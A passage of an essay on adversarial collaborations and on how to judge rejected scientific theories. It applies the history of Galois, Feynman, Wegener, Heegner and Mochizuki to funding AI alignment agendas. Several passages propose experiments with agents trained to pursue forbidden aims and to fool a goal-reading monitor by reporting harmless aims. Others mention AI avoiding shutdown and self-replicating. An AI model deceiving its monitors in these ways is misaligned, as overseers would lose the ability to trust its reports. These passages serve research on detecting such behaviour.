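That was typical of the best questions for the concerned group, but many others were uninformative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, describes a participant, Eve, who gave the same 3 percent chance of catastrophe whether or not AI played a part in major cyberattacks. Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

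A person's score for a question depends partly on how likely they think the event it asks about is. Sceptics said they would become ten times as worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they gave this only a 1 percent chance, so they expected to learn little from the question. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities for the events, the median score for this question rose more than a hundredfold. A team choosing tests should do this calculation too, since a test that one side expects to learn little from may be the one most likely to surprise it.

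### The cruxes they found

The same question about replication and shutdown also reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. In a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael started 22.7 percentage points apart.

| Chance of existential catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities by the end of 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
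| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would push the two further apart. On average the gap shrinks by about one point, but only because both think a negative finding is more likely, and that finding would reassure Yael. So even the best crux would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement.

For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would change theirs if superforecasters did, and concerned participants would if well-known alignment researchers did. Most participants probably assumed that these people would have seen good evidence, but an organiser cannot learn from this which experiment to run.

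People are also bad at predicting what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said two escalating AI disasters before 2030 would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. When they spent an hour on a more detailed version of the question, the median answer was 17 percent, below where they had started. Many concerned participants didn't expect particular new policies to affect their forecasts much, but the main reason they gave for changing their forecasts during the study was political attention to AI. An adversarial collaboration should therefore give participants time to reconsider their predictions before signing them.

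Unclear wording adds to the problem. One sceptic pointed out that evaluators could answer "Yes, but only barely" when asked whether the abilities were present. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was confused about how several of the questions would be judged.

Most of these questions won't resolve until 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament already have. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI's progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to benchmark results that then occurred.

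This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how quickly AI will improve. It matters less for the argument about catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century but doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to.

### Two theories of consciousness

A well-run collaboration can produce clear results without ruling out either theory. This happened in a contest between two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, says that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a unified whole, and its supporters look for this in the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene advocates, associates consciousness with information being broadcast across "large swathes of the brain" (Nautilus, *Inside the big bet on consciousness*).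 The prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this broadcast.

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, worked with the theories' leaders to design the experiments. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the main results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Both sides had agreed in advance on how to interpret the possible results.

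| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back | The prefrontal cortex too | Mostly at the back, with some information at the front |
| What happens while an image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active; the second burst was generally missing |
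| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and visual areas, briefly | The front and early visual areas did; areas at the back did not stay synchronised |

Each theory got something right and failed on a prediction that its leaders had signed. Integrated information theory required the lasting synchronisation because it holds that connections between areas determine what someone experiences. The workspace theory required the second burst because the image's disappearance changes what someone experiences, and the brain should broadcast that change. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that weak instruments can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared.

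Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the results confirmed their overall claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness, and counted two of their three predictions as successes. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium didn't declare either theory refuted. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

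A theory can survive a failed prediction because the prediction also depends on assumptions outside the theory's core. To get from "consciousness is integrated information" to a pattern of synchronised activity, a researcher also has to assume that this synchronisation reflects the right kind of connection and that the equipment can detect it. When the prediction fails, a supporter can give up one of these assumptions and keep the core. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this was a normal part of science. Replacing an assumption is reasonable if the new one leads to new predictions that come true. If supporters only ever replace assumptions after a failure, they are protecting the theory from evidence.

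Even so, neither side can now cite its failed prediction as support, and any replacement will have to explain data that both sides helped to collect. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the two theories, this time planned in monkeys and mice, and Tononi is one of its authors.

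The core claim of goal reading is that agents keep a record of their goals and act on it. If an experiment fails to find the record, the team can say that its method for reading the record wasn't good enough. The strong prefrontal response when the image appeared suggests how to rule out this excuse in advance. Each experiment needs a case where everyone agrees the method should work. If it works there and fails in the disputed case, the team can't easily blame the method.

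### A protocol for goal reading

Suppose the goal-reading team signs an agreement in January 2027 with the sceptic who gave its second premise a probability of 0.2. The team gave that premise 0.7, and the two sides agree about the other four. A funder pays a machine-learning researcher who works with neither side to act as arbiter. The arbiter chooses the models and keeps the test tasks secret until the team hands over its finished reader. Both sides predict the results of three tests, and the arbiter has to report the results by December.

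| Test | What happens | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing the record | The team alters the supposed goal record in agents trained to pursue an aim their user forbade, replacing that aim with one the arbiter chose | The agent pursues the new aim in at least 60 of 100 tasks, and in no more than 10 after a random alteration of the same size |
| 2. New kinds of task | A reader trained only on programming tasks picks the agent's aim from four options in 200 travel-booking tasks | It is right at least 120 times, and at least 20 times more often than a language model that sees only the agent's actions |
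| 3. Helping overseers | Engineers see 100 pairs of agents that differ only in whether they will take a forbidden shortcut, and say which one will | Engineers with readings are right about at least 75 pairs, and at least 15 more than engineers without them |

The first test uses disobedient agents to address the objection that the record might only describe what the user wants. In an obedient agent, altering either the record of what the user wants or the record of the agent's own goal could change its plans. In a disobedient agent the two records differ, so the team has to find the one the agent acts on. Before each test, the arbiter also tries the method on an agent with a simple goal that both sides agree the method should be able to read. If the method fails, the test doesn't count and the team gets one more attempt.

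Both sides then write down how likely each test is to pass, and what they would think of the whole agenda after seeing the results. The figures below are invented, and assume that a test has an 85 percent chance of passing if all the premises it depends on are true, and 15 percent otherwise. The first test depends on the second premise, the second test on the second and third, and the third test on the second, third and fourth. The team currently gives the agenda's whole argument a 16 percent chance of being right, and the sceptic gives it about 5 percent.

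| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's chance of a pass | 64% | 54% | 35% |
| Sceptic's chance of a pass | 29% | 26% | 21% |
| Team's view of the agenda after a pass / a fail | 21% / 7% | 25% / 5% | 39% / 4% |
| Sceptic's view of the agenda after a pass / a fail | 13% / 1% | 15% / 1% | 19% / 1% |
| Value of information for the team / the sceptic, as a share of the maximum | 5% / 18% | 9% / 20% | 24% / 25% |

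The two sides disagree about only one premise but give different odds on all three tests, because the later tests also depend on that premise. The third test is the most informative for both sides, but a pass would widen the gap between them from 11 points to about 20, and a fail wouldn't show which premise was wrong. The first test directly tests the premise they disagree about and would bring them closer whatever the result. A pair that could run only one test might reasonably choose the third if it mainly wanted to judge the agenda, or the first if it mainly wanted to settle the argument.

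These scores are much higher than those in the study of AI risk, partly because the example is tidy. An experiment on a premise also gives more evidence about that premise than any event before 2030 can give about the rest of the century.

The agreement also states how each side will respond to a result it doesn't expect. If the first test fails, the team will lower its probability for the second premise from 0.7 to about 0.3. If it passes, the sceptic will raise theirs from 0.2 to about 0.6. These figures follow from the odds both sides have already recorded, so anyone who finds them unacceptable should change the odds before signing. Afterwards, each side can propose one more experiment, and the joint report gives both sides' final probabilities and remaining disagreements.

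### When the dispute is about systems nobody has built

Another sceptic might accept everything in the team's table except the fifth premise, that goal reading will also work on more capable agents. The team gives it 0.6 and this sceptic gives it 0.3, which lowers the chance for the whole agenda from 16 percent to 8. No experiment in 2027 can settle this, but the two sides can often find a testable part of the disagreement by asking why the sceptic expects goal reading to fail.

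If the sceptic thinks that goal records get harder to read as models become more capable, the team can measure its accuracy on existing models, from weak to strong. It can also give the arbiter a full written method to apply to the next two suitable models that developers release. This is a fairer test than running the method again on old models, because the team can't adjust it to models it hasn't seen. If accuracy holds up on both new models, the sceptic should become somewhat less doubtful, though accuracy could still fall on later ones.

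If the sceptic instead expects future agents to deceive the reader deliberately, the trend is weak evidence, since today's agents may not be trying to. The team could train a current model to pursue a forbidden aim while the reader reports a harmless one. If the model learns to do this easily, that is strong evidence against the fifth premise. Failure would be weaker evidence in the premise's favour, because a more capable agent might still succeed.

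Some disagreement will remain, as most of it did after eight weeks of argument about AI risk. The pair should write down both probabilities, the reasons for them, an observation that would make each side reconsider, and a date to check for it. They should also ask whether anyone's decision depends on the difference. One participant in the 2023 study thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. A funder who supports any agenda with at least a 5 percent chance would fund goal reading whichever side's figure they used, but one who requires 10 percent would have to decide whose judgement about future systems to trust.

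## How to read a failure, from theories that experts rejected or could not follow

When experts reject a theory or can't follow it, its supporters often point to earlier theories that met the same reception and turned out to be right. Four well-known cases are Galois's theory of equations, Wegener's theory of continental drift, Feynman's diagrams and Heegner's proof in number theory. Experts mostly failed to understand Galois and Feynman. They gave specific reasons for rejecting Wegener and Heegner, and their main objection to Wegener was correct.

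### Experts who could not follow

In January 1831 Évariste Galois, who was 19, sent the French Academy of Sciences a memoir on which equations can be solved by radicals, meaning with a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots, like the quadratic formula. He had probably withdrawn his first version, and the Academy had lost his second. Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix reported on the memoir in July. Neumann (2015) translates and defends their report in *The Mathematical Writings*.

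The referees concentrated on one theorem, about equations of prime degree that don't factor into simpler equations with rational coefficients. Such an equation is solvable by radicals exactly when the other roots can be worked out by arithmetic from any two of them. Poisson and Lacroix wrote that they had made every effort to follow the proof, but that it was "neither clear enough nor well enough developed" for them to judge. They suggested waiting for Galois to publish the rest of his theory, because the parts might be easier to grasp together.

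They also objected that the theorem would be of little use even if it was true. To apply it, they would first have to know how an equation's roots depend on one another, and they wanted a condition they could check from the coefficients. Yet the theorem can settle some cases without anyone finding the roots. The equation x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 doesn't factor, and a rough graph shows that it has three real roots, so the other two are complex. By the theorem, if the equation were solvable by radicals, arithmetic on two of the real roots would give all the others. Arithmetic on real numbers gives only real numbers, so the equation isn't solvable by radicals.

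The report mostly reflected the referees' failure to understand the memoir. They couldn't restate the proof, and Neumann points out that they mistook one application for the memoir's purpose, which was to present a general theory. In *Évariste Galois' Preface written in Sainte Pélagie*, Galois complained from prison that Poisson had simply told a meeting he hadn't understood the memoir. Neumann still considers the report a model of good refereeing. The mathematician Jacques Tits said that even today he would nearly agree with Poisson about the memoir as Galois wrote it.

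Galois died after a duel in May 1832. In 1843 a friend gave his manuscripts to Joseph Liouville, who edited a mathematics journal. In one memoir, Galois had left a proof incomplete and written in the margin that he had no time. Liouville worked out the proof and published the memoir in 1846. Other mathematicians needed years to master it. Camille Jordan's 1870 book on the subject, which he described as only a commentary on Galois, ran to 667 pages.

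Richard Feynman could at least answer questions when he presented his diagrams to 27 other physicists in the spring of 1948, at an inn in the Pocono Mountains of Pennsylvania. They were worried about quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles and light interact, because it gave reasonable first approximations but infinite answers when anyone tried to refine them. Each diagram stood for one term in a long calculation, and each line or corner for a factor in that term, so a physicist could draw the possibilities and then write down the mathematics.

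Feynman's talk on his diagrams went badly, according to Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*. It came late in the day, after a marathon lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting to ask how the diagrams fitted the established principles of quantum physics, and others asked what the rules were. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Bohr objected that pictures of particles in space and time violate the uncertainty principle. Bohr took the diagrams for a claim about the paths that particles follow, but Feynman was using them to keep track of terms, so the objection came from a misunderstanding even though it sounds like a reasoned rejection.

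The confusion lasted for years. Hans Bethe, a leading expert on the theory who worked with Feynman at Cornell, repeatedly asked him for coaching. Robert Marshak, who had heard the talk, had to ask Feynman to do calculations for him.

Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist, supplied what the audience had asked for. By September 1948 he had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger. He proved that their methods were mathematically equivalent, which gave anyone who trusted Schwinger's method a reason to trust Feynman's. He also derived the diagrams from accepted principles and wrote step-by-step instructions for drawing them and turning them into equations.

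Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, two physicists whom Dyson had taught, then used the diagrams to calculate the strength of an electron's magnetism. They got 1.001147 in suitable units, which agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later other physicists found algebraic errors in the calculation, but correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place. In *Feynman's visualization of space-time processes*, Schweber mentions other quantities that physicists could both calculate and measure, including the Lamb shift, a small difference between energy levels in hydrogen.

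Few people learned the method from papers. Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. A graduate student in Pennsylvania, who had nobody nearby to teach him, was told to change his topic or drop out. So if an outsider reads about a new method and can't follow it, that is only weak evidence against the method.

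### Experts who gave a reason

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, to similar fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. Geologists understood this easily. Many thought animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank, and several attacked Wegener's theory at a symposium in New York in 1926.

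Their best objection was that nothing Wegener proposed could have moved the continents. He suggested a force that pushes land away from the poles as the Earth rotates, together with the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too small, and he was also right that continents couldn't plough through the solid rock of the ocean floor. Wegener had also accepted measurements that put Greenland's movement at tens of metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres.

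The critics had good reasons to reject Wegener's mechanism, but there can be strong evidence that something happened before anyone knows how. Their objection did not explain the fossils or the ice sheets, and they had to rely on sunken land bridges, for which there was little evidence. A few geologists sided with Wegener. Alexander du Toit documented matching rocks in South Africa and South America. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but it persuaded few people at the time.

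Wegener died in 1930, and the evidence that changed most geologists' minds came decades later. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they formed. In the 1950s physicists found that rocks from different continents implied different positions for the ancient magnetic pole, unless the continents had moved. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes that surveys had found in the ocean floor by proposing that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the field at the time, and spreads outwards. The pattern of stripes should then be the same on both sides of a ridge, and surveys soon confirmed that it was. By the end of the 1960s most geologists accepted Wegener's conclusion that continents move, but not his mechanism. In plate tectonics, the theory they adopted, continents and ocean floor move together as parts of larger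 plates.

Critics of Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin, also gave a specific objection, but they had misread him. Heegner had worked on a question that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. For example, if the system includes the square root of −5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians knew of nine systems built from the square root of a negative number in which factorisation is still unique. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved there was at most one more. Heegner published a proof in 1952 that there is no tenth.

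Mathematicians commonly said that Heegner's proof relied on an unproved conjecture by Heinrich Weber, and participants at a 1963 conference reaffirmed the view that the proof was wrong. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls finding Heegner's paper that year while working on his doctoral thesis. He writes that the charge was "absolutely false", because Heegner used the conjecture only in unrelated parts of the paper. Few mathematicians in 1952 still knew Weber's subject well enough to notice this.

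Stark and Alan Baker each published a proof of the result in the mid-1960s, and Stark also outlined how Heegner's argument worked. Heegner had died in 1965. Stark writes that Heegner's method could at least be turned into a valid proof. Caeiro and Darmon call the result the Heegner–Stark theorem. They explain that Heegner matched each number system of this kind with a point on a certain curve, where the point's coordinates are whole numbers, which left him the easier task of finding all such points.

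By the test's definitions, Heegner's critics hadn't given a reasoned rejection, because they couldn't have restated his proof correctly. Their mistake was hard to spot because their objection was so precise. Somebody might have caught it by asking them which line of his proof used Weber's conjecture.

### Theories that fared worse

From the 1880s to the 1930s, a group of Italian mathematicians led the world in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Two of them, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques, classified the main types of surface. The group relied heavily on shared geometric intuition, and its proofs became less reliable under Francesco Severi, who dominated its later years.

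Some results the school accepted were false. Severi claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface narrows to a point, like the middle of a double cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed such a surface with 65 nodes. In 1968 David Mumford disproved another of Severi's claims, about sets of points on surfaces. Other results were true but had faulty proofs.

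Oscar Zariski had studied with the Italians in Rome before moving to the United States. He lost confidence in many of their proofs while explaining them in a book published in 1935, and spent much of his career rebuilding the subject on algebra. Many of the older results survived, including most of the classification of surfaces. Severi never accepted that his arguments were inadequate.

The dispute over the abc conjecture has lasted since August 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in which he claimed to prove it. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with r, the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, and c is much larger. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any ε greater than zero, c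 is larger than r^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

The papers were long, full of new terms and dependent on Mochizuki's earlier work, and few people could follow them. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that it was his responsibility to convince other mathematicians, and not theirs to understand him. Colleagues tried to help. Yamashita, in *A Proof of the abc Conjecture after Mochizuki*, wrote a survey intended to be as self-contained as possible, and international workshops began in 2015. Many experts still couldn't tell where the key points of the argument were, according to LANA Project's *Project LANA Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026). (IUT is short for inter-universal Teichmüller theory, Mochizuki's name for his theory.)

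In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They later published an objection to one step, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Very roughly, Mochizuki attaches a size D to a curve and wants to show that D can't be too large. Suppose he could prove that 4D is at most D + 30. Then 3D is at most 30, so D is at most 10. His comparison uses two copies of the usual arithmetic, linked only through part of their structure. Scholze and Stix argued that matching up the copies consistently introduces a correction about as large as the gain. The inequality then becomes something like "4D is at most 4D + 30", which is true for every D and so doesn't limit its size.

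Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory keeps apart. *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2021) calls his critics the "redundant copies school". His institute's journal published the four papers that year, but this did not produce a consensus. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) takes a third position, arguing that a theorem Mochizuki relied on gives no way to produce the distinct copies the argument needs, but that Joshi's own theory does.

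The LANA Project is a team of just over ten people who want to check the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. One of its five core members is Yuichiro Hoshi, who works with Mochizuki and took part in the 2018 discussions. After five intensive meetings, the team narrowed the problem to one statement, that two ways of constructing the same comparison agree. It has no proof of this. The team thinks Scholze and Stix's objection doesn't by itself refute the strategy, because Mochizuki compares two calculations made within the same copy. The team's report gives no final verdict, although many members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could formalise.

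Scholze and Stix gave a specific objection, but Mochizuki never accepted their restatement of his theory, so their objection does not qualify as a reasoned rejection. The LANA Project's report is more informative because its members got stuck at the same step even though they worked with an expert on the theory and questioned Mochizuki directly.

Mochizuki has also taken up Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents it as a way to communicate as well as to verify, and offers a skeleton of the disputed step. According to the LANA Project, the code from his side still had many black boxes and wasn't a complete formal proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which makes the lack of a complete formal proof from Mochizuki's side more telling. But many mathematicians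 already understood the Fermat proof, and a missing step has to be found before anyone can formalise it.

In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and an anonymous collaborator had used Claude to prove a strong form of the abc conjecture. He released 41 files of theorem statements but had not yet published the proofs, according to a Chinese news report, 网易's *刚刚，Claude爆破数论领域，宣称解决abc猜想等数十个数学难题* (2026). A proof by a different method would show that the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it. Likewise, the new proofs in Heegner's case showed only that his conclusion was right. Mathematicians accepted his argument because Stark and others went back and read it.

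### The theories nobody remembers

Galois and Wegener are famous partly because they were right, so generalizing from them risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted. Suppose that over a century experts couldn't follow 1,000 theories, of which 20 were right, and that historians later wrote about 15 of the right ones and five of the wrong ones. Someone who read all the histories would conclude that three-quarters of the theories that baffled experts were right, when the true share was 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

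The bias can also hide theories that were right. Heegner's paper might still have a bad reputation if Stark hadn't been working on the same problem, and other correct papers may never have had such a reader.

A fairer estimate has to start from everything that experts rejected. In 2015 Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero published a study of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted about 6 percent of them, and 808 eventually appeared somewhere. On average, the editors and reviewers judged well. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers that reviewers scored lower received fewer than those they scored higher. But the journals rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

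That last result could have happened by chance. If the journals had chosen about 60 of the 808 papers at random, they would have had about a one in three chance of missing all 14. They were clearly not very good at spotting the most cited papers, but the numbers are too small to show that they did worse than random selection.

Citation counts measure attention, which depends on more than quality. A paper in a famous journal gets more readers, so acceptance probably raises the count. Vincent Calcagno and colleagues surveyed 923 biology journals in 2012 and found that papers first submitted to another journal received more citations than papers published by the first journal their authors tried, perhaps because revising after the rejection improved them. A count also can't show whether a paper is true, since scientists sometimes cite work to refute it and may ignore a correct proof for years.

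Neither study gives a success rate for theories that experts couldn't follow. Medical reviewers understand nearly everything they reject, and most medical papers don't ask them to learn a new set of concepts. The studies suggest that expert judgement is informative on average but poor at picking out the few papers that will matter most. That weakness matters more to a funder who supports many agendas in the hope that one succeeds than to a funder choosing a safe investment.

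### Signs that might tell them apart

Supporters of a rejected theory can point to several signs that it deserves another look. The table shows how well five of these signs fit the six cases.

| Case | Could people check results without accepting the theory? | Was there a capable translator? | Did outsiders learn it and reproduce results? | Did anyone answer the specific objections? | Time until experts accepted it |
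|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | Partly | Liouville, then Jordan | Yes, after his death | Not in his lifetime | 15 to 39 years |
| Wegener | Yes | Partly, du Toit and Holmes | Yes, with new kinds of evidence | Holmes in part, later plate tectonics | More than 50 years |
| Feynman | Yes | Dyson | Yes, within about two years | Dyson did | 1 to 5 years |
| Heegner | Partly | Stark | Yes | Stark did | About 15 years |
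| Later Italian school | Some results, and a few failed | Zariski, who found gaps | Many results, but not all | Often not | Accepted at first |
| Mochizuki | Not so far | Several people have tried | Not the disputed step | The two sides disagree | Not accepted after 14 years |

The number of years since a theory appeared is the least useful sign, and the hours that competent people have spent trying to understand it are more informative. Mochizuki has waited about as long as Galois's memoir waited for publication, and much less time than Wegener's theory took to be accepted. But hardly anyone read Galois's memoir in those years, while able mathematicians have spent a great deal of time on Mochizuki's papers.

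An author's own replies are also a poor guide to whether a theory is right. Galois, Wegener and Heegner died before anyone settled the objections to their work, and Mochizuki has replied at great length. A better guide is whether anyone has closed the gap the critics identified.

Nearly every theory in the table had a translator, so having one doesn't separate the two groups either. The groups differ in what came of the translator's work. Dyson produced rules that people who didn't know the theory could use, and Jordan built a subject on Galois's ideas. Zariski tried to explain the Italian proofs and found that some of them were flawed. The LANA Project's attempt led to a precise statement that the project couldn't prove.

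Outsiders reproduced results in all four of the vindicated cases, and this sign fits best. But it is close to what acceptance means, so it usually comes too late to predict anything. It is more helpful to check early on whether the first few capable people who learned the theory got results with it. Karplus and Kroll did within about two years.

Results that anyone can check seem to speed up a theory's acceptance, provided that rival theories don't predict the same results. Feynman's method gave numbers that experimenters could measure. Wegener had plenty of evidence, but geologists who believed in land bridges could explain the fossils without continental drift. Land bridges couldn't explain the matching magnetic stripes on both sides of an ocean ridge.

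Mathematicians can now check a result without understanding it. After Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they tested it with a formally verified program, as the program's creator describes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Poisson could have recommended a proof he couldn't follow if Galois had been able to send one that a program could check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers should still run some tests on Lean code written by AI before relying on it.

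A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation published with it is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about fluid flow didn't match the written proof. A sceptic can therefore be right that the written argument makes no sense, even when a computer has confirmed the theorem.

The six cases were chosen because their outcomes were already known, so they can't show how reliable any of these signs is. They are most useful for deciding what to do after a failure.

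### What an alignment agenda could show now

An alignment team can produce several of these signs with today's systems. The goal-reading team, for example, can do so without convincing anyone that networks have goals. If its readings help engineers spot agents that are about to cheat, sceptics will need another explanation for that. But if engineers do just as well without the readings, sceptics can explain them without the theory, as Wegener's critics explained his fossils without continental drift.

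A wrong mechanism would weaken the case for goal reading more than it weakened Wegener's case for continental drift. Wegener's claim was about the past, so later scientists could find evidence for it. The team's most important claim is about agents that nobody has built, so that kind of evidence doesn't exist yet. If a critic refuted the team's account of why agents store goals, its readings of current agents might still be accurate, but it would lose its main reason to trust readings of future agents.

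Feynman's diagrams show how a successful method can fail in a new setting. In quantum electrodynamics, each additional photon that two electrons exchange makes a term roughly 137 times smaller, so physicists can stop after a few terms. When they applied the diagrams to nuclear forces, each additional exchange made the term between 7 and 57 times larger. Feynman wrote to Enrico Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" He could give this warning because he knew the method depended on the terms getting smaller. The goal-reading team should also be able to name a condition its method depends on, such as agents not learning to hide their goals from the goal reader, and keep checking whether it is true.

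Work on agent foundations can produce theorems whose proofs a computer can now check. Checking them would remove any doubt about the proofs, but Open Philanthropy's advisers mainly doubted whether the theorems would help anyone align an AI system. The favourable review of logical induction in 2017 did not settle that question either.

A team can also look for a translator. Dyson was effective because he knew both Schwinger's and Feynman's methods and could show sceptics that one followed from the other. For goal reading, the translator might be a researcher from another group who can rebuild the method from techniques the critics already use. The translator would write instructions, and a third group that had never met the team would try to follow them. If the third group fails, the team should invite that group to visit before drawing conclusions, because so few physicists learned Feynman's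 method from papers alone.

How much an outsider's confusion should count depends on how much help they have had. If a machine-learning researcher is lost after ten hours, the document needs work. If the same researcher spends six months with the team and still can't predict which patterns the team will call goals, the concept is probably at fault. The team should then ask the researcher to do what the LANA Project did and identify the exact statement where they got stuck.

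When an outsider gives a specific objection, the team can ask two questions that would have helped in earlier disputes. The first, drawn from Heegner's case, is where the argument uses the claim that the critic disputes. The second, drawn from Wegener's, is what would still be true if the critic were right. For example, goal reading could still work if a critic showed that the record differs from task to task, since the team could build separate readers, but not if the critic showed that agents act on no such record at all.

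An alignment team can't count on having decades to win experts over. Geologists lost little by taking 50 years to accept continental drift, but an alignment agenda has failed if experts accept it only after companies have deployed the systems it was meant for. If nobody could follow an agenda, a funder might, rather than just turn it down, pay a small sum for a translator and a few long visits, and set a date to decide again.

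Funders could also start keeping a full list of the agendas they reject, which we lack for theories rejected in the past. For each agenda, they would record whether the reviewers could not follow it or had a specific objection, and what each side expected to happen. After five years, someone with no stake in the decisions could check which of the rejected agendas had produced results that other researchers use. The list has to be written now because most of the agendas will probably have been forgotten by then.

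## How an unsound agenda can pass

Reviewers can also approve an unsound agenda, and a list of rejected agendas won't include this mistake. They may approve a false claim because the team explained it persuasively. The team may also have changed its concepts or its choice of problem to suit the reviewers, who then approve something other than the work that matters.

### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

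In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues showed people psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking someone else's point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why it happens.

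*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Mentioning brain scans made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts, who liked good explanations less when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

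Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people and again found that the neuroscience mostly impressed those with less expertise. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small difference. Even some experts with several years in academia gave the bad explanations 2 or 3 points. But in ratings of a single explanation collected over 15 years, 887 biology students liked the good version best without neuroscience. Väth and colleagues also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found a mild effect that was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged whether something was convincing. A team should therefore ask outsiders how well the evidence supports each premise, because asking whether the explanation was satisfying makes this error more likely.

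The added text seems to matter more than pictures, since *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2015) found little evidence that brain images are unusually persuasive. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that people also prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes or give the phenomenon an empty label. A team that keeps adding material in response to questions may therefore win approval without answering them.

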